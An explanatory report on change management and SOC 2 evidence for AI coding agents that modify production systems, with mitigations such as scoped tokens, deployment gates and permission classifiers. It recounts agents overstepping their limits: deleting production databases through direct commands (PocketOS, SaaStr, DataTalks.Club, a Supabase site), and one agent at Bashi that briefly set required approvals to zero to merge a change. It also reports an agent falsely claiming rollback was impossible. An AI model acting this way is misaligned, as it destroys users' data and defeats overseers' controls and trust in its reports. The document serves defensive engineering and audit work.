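# Change management for coding agents that modify production systems, and its effect on SOC 2 compliance

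## What does change management require, and what do coding agents change about it?

Change management is how an organisation decides which changes to its computer systems may go ahead, and keeps evidence of what it did. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, defines a change as the addition, modification or removal of "anything that could have an effect on IT services" (quoted in IT Process Maps' *Change Management*). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a sequence that runs from proposal and justification through implementation, testing and review, and it also covers unscheduled and unauthorised changes (reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*). Both definitions cover much more than program code, so resizing a server, adding an access rule and deleting a storage volume are all changes.

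A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs commands and calls tools over many steps, with little or no approval of each one. Software companies now let these agents write, review, merge and release changes. Most rules for this work date from a time when only staff with logins did it.

### One change, followed to the live system

Suppose a company sells invoicing software, and a customer in the UK complains that due dates show the month before the day. A support worker opens a ticket, which records who asked for the change and why. A developer starts a branch (a separate line of work on a copy of the code), edits the three lines that format the date, and saves the edit as a commit. A commit is a snapshot of the code with an author's name, a time and an identifier computed from its contents. Saving any further edit creates a new commit with a new identifier, so the company can link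 each test result or approval to the exact version it covers.

Production, the live systems and data that customers use, still runs the old code. To get the fix there, the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes that goes through checks and review before it joins a shared branch, usually named "main". The hosting platform, such as GitHub, stores the account that opened the request, the time, and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, called the diff.

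Automated tests now run on the proposed code. If the company has made one of them a required check, the platform blocks the merge into the shared branch until that test passes. The platform records the check's name, the commit it ran on, its start and finish times, and its result. A colleague then reads the diff and approves it, and the platform records the approving account, the verdict, the commit and the time.

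Branch protection enforces these steps through repository settings that block a merge until stated conditions are met. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the available conditions, including a set number of approving reviews, named checks, and approval of the latest push by someone other than the person who pushed it. An administrator can also have GitHub dismiss an approval when later commits change the reviewed diff. Without a setting like this, a developer could get approval for a harmless edit and then add an unreviewed one. By default, none of these restrictions apply to people with administrator rights, but a company can change that.

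Once the conditions for merging are met, someone merges the change into the shared branch, and the platform records which account did so and when. Deployment then puts the merged code onto the production machines and starts it there. An automated pipeline usually does this and logs which commit it released, when, and whether the release succeeded. In some companies, merging into a particular branch triggers deployment automatically, so the merge is the last point at which a person can reject the change.

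### Four controls and the dangers they address

The date fix passed through four controls on its way, or had them in reserve.

Approval means that someone with authority agrees to a change before it takes effect. It mainly guards against errors. For example, the colleague might notice that the new date format also goes into a file for the tax office, which expects the old one. Under NIST's control, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, organisations should approve or disapprove each proposed change after considering its effects on security and privacy, and document the decision.

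Segregation of duties is the rule that no single party can both make and authorise a change. It guards against fraud. A developer who can release code alone could redirect customers' payments to a private account, but under the rule would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. People often confuse approval with segregation because one click by a colleague supplies both, but a founder who approves their own change has provided approval without segregation. Sathyanarayanan (2023), writing as an auditor in *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, asks only that, at a minimum, more than one person be aware of any change that reaches production.

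The audit trail is the set of records that lets an outsider reconstruct who changed what, when, on whose authority and after which tests. It keeps people accountable for changes, but a gap in any of these records weakens the whole trail. Sathyanarayanan observes that some teams approve changes in a chat program and some companies delete their chat logs after 60 to 90 days, so the evidence of an approval may be gone by the time of the audit.

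Rollback returns a system to its state before a change, which limits lasting damage. The company can easily roll back the date fix by redeploying the previous commit. Rollback would be harder if the faulty release had also rewritten the dates stored in the database, because redeploying the old code would not restore them and the company would need a backup.

These requirements extend beyond software start-ups. NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, has separate entries for controlling changes, separating duties, generating audit records and retaining previous configurations.

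Some controls prevent a bad change, such as branch protection, and others detect it afterwards, such as a monthly review of the repository's log. A company needs both, because anyone with the right permissions can switch off a preventive control. Sathyanarayanan has often found that engineers can edit the branch rules at will, which lets them set the number of required reviewers to zero. The same article recommends a mix of preventive and detective controls, which are limiting who can edit the rules to a few people, requiring a second administrator to approve any edit, alerting all administrators when an edit happens, and reviewing the log monthly or quarterly.

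An agent has since done what that article warned of. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of agent-driven development at Bashi AI, a London start-up whose software analyses credit applications. Manji is the company's technical lead. On 29 September 2026, an agent issued a script that set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the number ten seconds later. Anyone who checked the setting at any other time that day would have found it in order, so only a history of the setting or an alert would have revealed the change.

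Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university IT department's guide based on ITIL, divides changes into standard, normal and emergency ones, with different procedures for each. Standard changes are routine and low-risk, follow a documented procedure, and are authorised in advance. Normal changes need an assessment in proportion to their risk, then a decision from whoever has authority over them. ITIL's current edition encourages organisations to decentralise that decision, for example through peer review or automated testing, so it does not require a committee or even a human to review each change. Companies could therefore argue for lighter review of agents' work. But standard changes are authorised in advance because their procedure is the same each time, and new code written by an agent does not obviously qualify as a standard change, however small it is.

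An emergency change is made first and approved afterwards, under a written procedure, because a service is down or an attacker is inside. The weak point is the later approval, which may never happen. In late September and early October, Bashi made 17 merges into its protected branches without the approval or the test evidence that its rule required. Sixteen of them were made under a recorded emergency change during security repairs. Thirteen of the 17 were approved later, and four never were.

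### Why customers ask for a SOC 2 report

A business that hands its data to a software supplier can seldom inspect the supplier's change management, and may ask for a SOC 2 report instead. In this report, a licensed public accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, judging them against the Trust Services Criteria, which a committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets, as AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) explains. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and one of them, CC8.1, concerns change management. arc42's *SOC 2* stresses that the result is a report, not a certificate. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a type 2 report contains management's description of the system, management's written assertion about its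 controls, and the auditor's opinion together with the tests behind it. A type 1 report covers only whether the controls are well designed, while a type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period. SOC 2 reports are restricted to readers who know enough about the system to interpret them, such as customers, prospective customers and regulators. Bashi started preparing for its audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it would protect their confidential financial documents.

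### What agents alter

Every record in the story of the date fix names an account, and the reader assumes that each account stands for one person. At Bashi, agents worked through the three engineers' logins, so the assumption was false, but the records didn't show that. Manji traces one change of typical size and speed. It came from an engineer's account, ran to 922 changed lines, and carried markers of agent authorship on all four of its original commits. After it passed the required check, a script brought the branch up to date with main, an engineer's account approved the final version, the check passed again, and the technical lead's account merged the change 0.7 minutes later. GitHub records the author, the approving account, the approved version, the test result and the time of the merge, but not who decided to approve the change or who decided to merge it.

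From 3 October to 16 October 2026, Bashi merged 263 pull requests into its main branch, excluding those from an automated updating tool, and all 263 had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only such approval, through the technical lead's account. Manji had made the decision behind some of the approvals that agents submitted this way and had left others to the agent, but no one recorded which were which. The evidence comes from one small company, as described by the person who directed the agents, and the company chose to lend them human logins. A company that gives each agent its own identity starts from a better position. Still, the study shows that a repository can look exactly like it has a working two-person control when a second person may never have reviewed the changes.

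Agents also produce changes faster than people can read them. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reports about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The 30,000 figure looks more like a record day than an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart, which shows nearly 1,000 changes per weekday in January, about 17,000 in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Reading 17,000 changes for ten minutes each would take more than 2,800 hours, a full working day for about 350 people.

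Few companies work at that scale, but others are moving in the same direction. Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that its engineers used AI to go from about 30 pull requests a day to about 70. Reviewers respond by reading less of each change. Claude writes roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Wang and two colleagues write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) that the team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing the number of incidents or reverted changes. That is a coherent engineering target, but it does not require a second person to read every change, which is what many outsiders take an approval to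 mean.

Agents can also work so fast that steps happen out of order. On 14 October an agent at Bashi merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. For six of them, the required check on the merged version began about 8 to 11 minutes after the merge. These merges went into working branches that Bashi's rule did not cover, and the combined change met the full rule before it entered main, so no untested code reached customers. Manji points out that a person with a short script could have been just as quick. The difference was that agents ran such scripts routinely, many times a day.

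### Two routes to production

Everything so far concerns merged code changes. The agent's edit goes into a pull request and, once it meets any branch protection rules, is merged into the shared branch. The deployment pipeline then releases it to production. The agent doesn't need access to production because the pipeline has its own.

An agent can also change production by direct command, using a password, key or token to delete a volume, restart a server or alter rows in the live system. There is no pull request, so no colleague approves the change, no required checks run, and branch protection doesn't apply. What the agent can do depends on the credential's permissions and any confirmation the receiving service requires, and the only record may be in that service's own log. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that in April 2026 a direct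 command deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. After a bad merge, the previous version of the code is still in the repository, but after a destructive command, a backup may be the only way to recover.

System administrators have always been able to change production systems by direct command, and change management has long had rules for it. NIST's control on access, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-5*, allows only qualified and authorised people to access a system to start changes. Open Security Architecture lists stricter options, which require two people to authorise changes to chosen components and limit who may alter anything in production. Sathyanarayanan tells auditors to find out who has privileged access to production, and warns them against taking their list of changes from the ticketing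 system alone, which may not include changes made by direct command.

The boundary between the routes can shift. If a company describes its servers and networks in files and lets only the pipeline act on those files, its infrastructure changes go through pull requests, where colleagues can review them. A pull request can also contain a script that alters live data when the pipeline deploys it, and that data needs the same care as if an agent had changed it with a direct command. Some direct commands don't touch a live system but let through code that does. When an agent suspended Bashi's approval rule for ten seconds, it changed a setting in the repository, which let an unapproved pull request go through by the ordinary route.

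## What happened when agents damaged production systems?

The best-documented case is that of PocketOS, a car rental software supplier, because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published detailed accounts, and each company corrects the other's account in places. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, and its developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

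### PocketOS, April 2026

According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post on X by the founder, Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of disk storage on Railway. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give Railway commands on a customer's behalf. It used the token to send a single request containing the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

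The deletion happened on 24 April. Crane's own post places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) instead describes Sunday as the day after the incident, which would make it Saturday 25 April.

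Crane and Railway also disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. Crane says every Railway token is all-powerful because customers can't limit one by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's published reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to a single workspace, a single project or one environment within a project, but this token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest token. A token confined to staging should have stopped this deletion. But PocketOS needed a token that allowed domain changes and forbade deletions, and Abdelwahab lists none apart from a login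 scheme meant for third-party apps.

The agent's instructions, as Crane quotes them, forbade destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule covers only git, the program that manages versions of code, and the deletion was a request to Railway, a hosting company. A person would still have understood the intent. More importantly, the rule was only text that the model read, and no software between the agent and Railway enforced it. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but its API deleted them immediately, without asking for confirmation.

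The reports of permanent loss also came from Crane's post. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to have been deleted too, and PocketOS restored the newest copy it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything newer.

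Railway recovered PocketOS's data. It keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as data-centre fires, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post dated the next day, 27 April, a difference that time zones could explain. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes after Railway connected with Crane. Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data back, and Crane has confirmed the recovery. By both parties' accounts, PocketOS lost about two days of normal operation but did not permanently lose any data.

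PocketOS could not have counted on that rescue. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had used the same command to resolve a storage conflict and deleted the wrong volume (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, so Railway's staff knew about the missing safeguard before the PocketOS incident. The customer's post doesn't mention an agent, so it looks like a person made much the same mistake.

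Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API would now be recoverable for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway has delayed the deletion of backups and will review how it presents tokens. These fixes help with rollback but do little for approval. Abdelwahab describes no new confirmation step for API requests, so an agent holding a broad token can presumably still start a deletion, and someone has to notice within two days to recover the data. In the same post, Railway promotes Guardrails, a feature that lets administrators disable certain actions for other staff. At the time, it covered only two actions, both related to making a service reachable from the public internet, so it could not block deletions.

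Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A language model generates text that fits the conversation so far, and an admission is a likely response when an upset user asks for an explanation. The answer can be right about which commands ran, because those are in the transcript, but it does not establish why the model issued them. Railway's account supports the facts that matter most for change management, which are the request and how much the token allowed.

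### A code freeze and a missing file

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service where people build software by describing it to an AI, deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community for software founders. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, quotes the agent's apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part". SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had instructed the agent to observe a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He complained afterwards that Replit offered no way to enforce one. The agent already had access to the live database because it used the same database during development. It wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

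Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not edit. The separation matters more because it protects live data even when an agent ignores its user's instructions.

In early 2026, Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a free training site run by Alexey Grigorev. He had asked the agent to move a second website into the same Amazon cloud account. The agent used Terraform, which creates and removes servers to match a written description and keeps a file listing everything it has built. That file was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed yet, and the agent created duplicates. Grigorev then supplied the file, and the agent ran `terraform destroy` to clean up, using his own access to the account. Because the file listed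 the live training site, the command deleted the site and its database.

The command deleted the database and its snapshots. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) includes this loss in a list of similar cases. The database held two and a half years of course records. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about a day later. Grigorev then turned on deletion protection, set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and stopped letting the agent run destructive commands.

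Terraform can print a plan of what it will create and remove, so that people can review infrastructure changes before they happen. The plan only helps if someone other than the agent has to approve it. In this incident the agent could go from the plan to the deletion without approval, so the case belongs with those in which agents ran commands directly, even though the infrastructure was described in files.

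### A live database in the wrong field, July 2026

In late July 2026, a command emptied a live database even though its name suggests a harmless comparison. Most of the commands described so far sounded dangerous.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a developer who was reworking some pages of a personal website that compares software tools. The developer deliberately gave Claude Opus 5 the production credential for the site's database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands directly on the database and fix problems with the content and the schema (the structure of the tables). The agent used Prisma, a database toolkit, to run `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema.

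To make the comparison, Prisma can use a disposable "shadow database", which it wipes before replaying the project's past schema changes, called migrations. The agent entered the live database's address in the field for the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the live database and began to rebuild its tables from an outdated set of migrations. This damaged all 22 tables, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations had never included them. The agent stopped after a few minutes and told the developer what had happened. Most of the data was recovered from backups and other sources, but the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site and refill the database.

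The account comes from the developer's Reddit post. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, which dates the case to 28 July, also attributes it to the developer's report. The mechanism is easier to trust than the rest of the story because Prisma's maker describes it too. Madden, writing for the company, confirms that Prisma wiped the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The only safeguard was a warning in the documentation against using the same address for the shadow and main databases. A filter for words like "drop" or "delete" would have let the command through, because the danger lay in a database address.

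Madden argues that such losses are really failures of tools, not agents. Prisma had an interest in this argument because it was selling a new version at the time, but some of the supporting detail is hard to dismiss. When a warning blocked an automated run, the error message in some database tools named the option that would override the warning, so an agent trying to finish its task could add it. Madden attributes the loss of 87 tables in another project to this pattern, combined with a settings file that pointed at production.

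Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no command to reset a database. Its migrations run only if the database is at the exact version they require, which should catch many cases where the database address is wrong. These protections are better than a warning, but Madden admits that no tool can stop a program that holds the production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command.

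An agent wiped the production database at Wisp, a blogging service with a careful release process. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* says that its automated pipeline could run only two Prisma commands on that database, both of them safe. The wipe came from an ad-hoc session in which the agent picked up production credentials, without looking for them, from a settings file in its working folder. Without that file, the same command would have run on a local test database and done no harm. The pipeline was sound and a review would have found it so, but the agent ran the command outside it.

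### Amazon, December 2025 to March 2026

Small companies can be casual about access to production. Amazon has long-established rules for it, so its outages should be a better test, but the company disputes much of the press reporting on them.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. The exact task and command are not public. Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

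Amazon replied in a post, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

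The two accounts of the cause are compatible. A role with too many permissions lets either a person or an agent delete an environment, and a second approver might have stopped either one. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which is close to the control that the newspaper's sources said was missing.

Amazon and the newspaper disagree more sharply about a second incident, which employees linked to Amazon Q Developer, an older assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote in its post that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". GeekWire noted the discrepancy. The statements could both be true if the incident affected an internal system, but too little is public to reconstruct what happened.

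*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a single week in March, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back months. Someone removed the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. On 11 March, Amazon published a second correction, three weeks after the first according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

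If that is right, the March case differs from all the others because a person made the change. A change record would not normally show that the idea came from an AI tool. AI is also not the only possible cause. Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* notes that several engineers had blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents.

Reports of what Amazon changed afterwards conflict too. Several outlets wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026), and Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports the same denial. But NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of the most important retail systems, in which engineers must get two reviews and document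 each change before deploying it.

Those reports are compatible. As described, the two-review rule applies to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it, so Amazon can tighten approval and still deny having special approval rules for AI. A general rule is also easier to enforce because nobody has to determine how much of a change came from an AI tool. The reset is consistent with press accounts of another internal document, which attribute the largest March outage to a change that skipped Amazon's formal approval process.

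### The cases set against the four controls

The table covers the five cases in which an agent itself did the damage, plus the March outage for comparison. It omits Wisp because less is known about what Wisp lost and recovered.

| Case | Route | Approval | Segregation of duties | Audit trail | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Direct command | None; the rule against destructive commands was text | None; one token was enough | Railway identified the request and the token | Host restored all data after about two days |
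| SaaStr, July 2025 | Direct command | Freeze given as an instruction | None | Chat transcript | Worked, though the agent had said it couldn't |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | Direct command, through Terraform | No separate approval of the deletion | None; the agent used the developer's access | Developer's own account | Amazon restored a hidden copy after about a day |
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Apparently direct command | Default prompt existed; the role allowed too much | Second approval normally required, absent here | Internal review, unpublished | Service returned after 13 hours |
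| Supabase site, July 2026 | Direct command | None for individual commands | None; a personal project | Agent's messages and the developer's post | Most data recovered |
| Amazon retail, March 2026 | A person's change, on an AI tool's advice | Reportedly skipped in the largest outage | Two reviews required afterwards | Internal documents, seen by the press | Site returned; the largest outage lasted six hours |

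Merged code does not appear to have caused the damage in any of the five agent cases. Branch protection would not have helped, and an auditor who sampled the company's pull requests would have found nothing wrong. The agents reached production with credentials that people had left where the agents could find them, given to the agents directly, or scoped too broadly, so controlling credentials matters more in these cases than reviewing code.

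Public incident reports will overstate the share of damage that comes from agents' direct commands, so they don't show that merged code is safe. A deleted database is newsworthy and obvious within minutes, whereas a bad merge usually causes an ordinary bug, which a developer fixes without asking whether an agent wrote the code.

Recovery went better than the owners had reason to expect. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club got their data back from copies they hadn't known about, and SaaStr recovered only because its founder tried a recovery method the agent had ruled out. A company that had tested its restore procedure would have known in advance what it could recover.

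Most of these accounts come from one party, often a customer with a grievance or a supplier with a reputation to protect. They also don't show how often such damage occurs. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells security software for AI agents, collects 188 cases in which agents did harm with no attacker involved. Nobody has counted the agent sessions that did no harm, and there is no matching count for people with the same access. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

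## How can an agent be prevented from changing production outside the approved process?

PocketOS had given its agent a written rule against destructive commands, and SaaStr's founder had ordered a code freeze. Each agent deleted a production database anyway, because it had working access to it.

An instruction such as "do not touch production" is part of the text a language model reads in a session. It makes a deletion less likely, but the model still has to recognise when the rule applies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists misbehaviour from the company's own incident log, including an agent that attempted migrations on a production database. It also describes honest mistakes, in which an agent takes a shared resource for a test one. Such an agent can delete a production resource while trying to follow the instruction.

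Withholding a permission restricts an agent regardless of the model's reasoning, because the database checks the credential on each request and rejects actions the credential doesn't cover. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes permission rules, which the program enforces, from instructions, which only shape what the model tries to do. Instructions are still worth writing because they keep the agent from attempting things that will fail, but a company shouldn't count them as a control.

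### Keeping production out of the agent's environment

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent generates can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment has. The most dependable defence is therefore to run the agent in an environment with no production credentials. That is hard to arrange on a developer's laptop, because the developer has often already logged in to the cloud provider, and an agent started there gets the same access. A hosted container starts empty, and the company adds only what the task needs.

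GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can't read the deployment pipeline's secrets, because GitHub keeps them in a separate store from the secrets that administrators let the agent use. Administrators can also restrict which internet addresses the agent can reach. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), they can set the list of allowed addresses for the whole organisation and stop individual repositories from adding to it, though by default these choices are left to each repository. The list helps less when staging and production are reached through the same hosting company's address, because allowing one allows the other.

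Development also needs its own database, with its own password. Replit introduced this separation after the SaaStr deletion. It works only if the credential for one database can't open the other, and an agent with a token for the whole hosting account can still reach both.

These measures prevent accidents like the one at Wisp, in which an agent uses credentials it has found. They don't help when a developer deliberately gives the agent the production password, as the owner of the Supabase site did, or when a harmful change reaches production through the pipeline.

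### Narrow tokens with short lives

When a task requires access to an outside service, the company can limit the agent's token to one resource, one kind of action and a short lifetime.

Limits on the kind of action are often the hardest to get, because the service has to offer them. PocketOS wanted a token that could only edit web domains, but Railway had no such token. npm, the JavaScript package registry that GitHub owns, now offers this kind of limit. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a token that lets an automated process submit a new version of a package but not publish it. A maintainer has to approve the release with two-factor authentication. The token keeps some other write permissions, including the right to mark versions as deprecated, so whoever issues it should check the full list of permissions rather than rely on the name.

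If tokens expire quickly, a forgotten one soon stops working. GitHub revokes Copilot's token when the agent's session ends. According to *GitHub removes PAT requirement for agentic workflows*, companies can also replace a developer's personal token with one tied to a single workflow run, so the agent's authority no longer comes from one person's account. The PocketOS agent couldn't have used an expired token, but expiry doesn't prevent damage while a token is still valid.

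Companies tend to lose track of the tokens they have issued. In September 2026, GitHub began letting enterprise owners export a list of every credential that can access their enterprise, with each credential's owner, permissions, expiry date and last use (GitHub, 2026). Reviewing this list monthly should reveal tokens that never expire or have gone unused for a long time.

Official guidance on agent identity is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which NIST lists as a draft, describes a possible NIST project. The project's possible use cases include software development and deployment pipelines, and a practical guide would follow if it goes ahead, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Galluzzo (2026) reported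 in November, in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the draft had drawn more than 600 formal responses. For now, companies have NIST's general rules on who may change a system and vendors' documentation.

### One service that can change production

If neither agents nor developers hold production credentials in their daily work, the deployment service has to release the software. Ideally, it's the only identity with standing permission to change production.

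GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes one such gate. An administrator defines an environment called "production, " stores the production password in it, and lists up to six people or teams as reviewers. Any deployment job that names this environment pauses and can't read the password until one of them approves it. The administrator can also bar whoever started the deployment from approving it, and can accept deployments only from chosen branches, which excludes the agent's own branch.

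By default, administrators can bypass these rules, though the company can switch that off. If a repository has no protected branches, the option to deploy only from protected branches lets every branch deploy. Required reviewers for private repositories aren't available on GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, so a small company may have to pay for Enterprise or build the approval step elsewhere.

GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that run on a repository's code, also need protection before the merge. By default, they don't run on Copilot's pull requests until someone with write access has looked at the code and approved the run. GitHub warns that turning this off may let unreviewed code write to the repository or access its secrets.

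The deployment service stops direct commands, but it will carry out any change a reviewer approves, including a migration that deletes a table.

### Separating the plan from the execution

Because Terraform can print its plan without carrying it out, a company can use one identity to propose infrastructure changes and another to make them. The agent edits the infrastructure description and opens a pull request. The pipeline computes the plan using read-only access and posts it for review. After approval, the deployment service carries out the plan with a credential the agent has never held. It's better for the pipeline to compute the plan than the agent, because this requires reading Terraform's record of the infrastructure, which can contain passwords in plain text.

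At DataTalks.Club, a plan posted for approval would have listed the live training site and its database among the things to destroy. A reviewer still has to read the plan, and can easily miss a single deletion in several hundred lines. A company can reduce that risk by requiring a further approval for any plan that includes a deletion.

The approved plan must also be the one that runs. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes that each approval cover an exact version and expire after a set time, and that the system recheck it immediately before a merge or deployment. Otherwise, a plan approved on Monday could run on Thursday against infrastructure that has since changed. The paper is a design proposal and does not claim proven results in production, but the recheck adds little overhead. Terraform already does part of it by rejecting a saved plan if Terraform's record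 of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was saved.

### Permission rules, hooks and prompts

Coding agents also have their own controls. In Claude Code, an administrator can write rules that deny an action, prompt the user about it, or allow it. The program checks them in that order, so an "allow" rule can't make an exception to a "deny" rule. The company can also supply a script, called a hook, that the program runs before each action. A hook can block the action, force a prompt, or let the action proceed, but it can't override a "deny" rule. According to Anthropic, individual users can't override rules that the company puts in managed settings.

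According to Koch, GitLab also applies "allow", "ask" and "deny" policies to its own agents and to outside agents connected through its tool interface. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a sandbox that limits what it can technically do and a separate approval policy that sets when it must ask. OpenAI's own staff use Codex under both controls. The company lets Codex view the state and logs of its server clusters without asking, limits which internet addresses it can reach, and sets requirements that employees can't change (OpenAI, 2026).

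Many of these rules are weak because they match the text of a command. Anthropic says such a rule is not a security boundary around the program it names, and recommends the sandbox for that purpose. The University of Vermont notes in a guide for its users that the operating system enforces the sandbox regardless of what the command does. A sandbox doesn't block harmful requests over a connection it has allowed, so companies also need the limits on credentials.

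A more common complaint is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which judges each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

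Anthropic was promoting the classifier at the time, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. In Anthropic's earlier, less favorable test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, often because it treated something the user had said as permission for more than the user meant. OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that this reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overstepping and cut stops for human approval about 200-fold, but that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

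A classifier is probably a better default than a tired person approving one prompt after another. But a control that misses one dangerous action in ten, or one in six, can't be the only protection for a production database. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Who can change the rules

Anyone who can edit the settings for these gates can turn them off. That includes an agent working through an administrator's login, as Bashi found when an agent suspended its approval rule. Only people whose accounts the agent cannot use must therefore have the right to change branch protection.

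GitHub builds some of this into Copilot cloud agent. The agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge its own pull requests, and the person who asked for the work can't approve them either. Since September, administrators have been able to let a separate Copilot reviewer approve pull requests, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), but this is off by default. The agent's limits are part of GitHub's product, so they don't protect a company that runs another agent under an engineer's own login.

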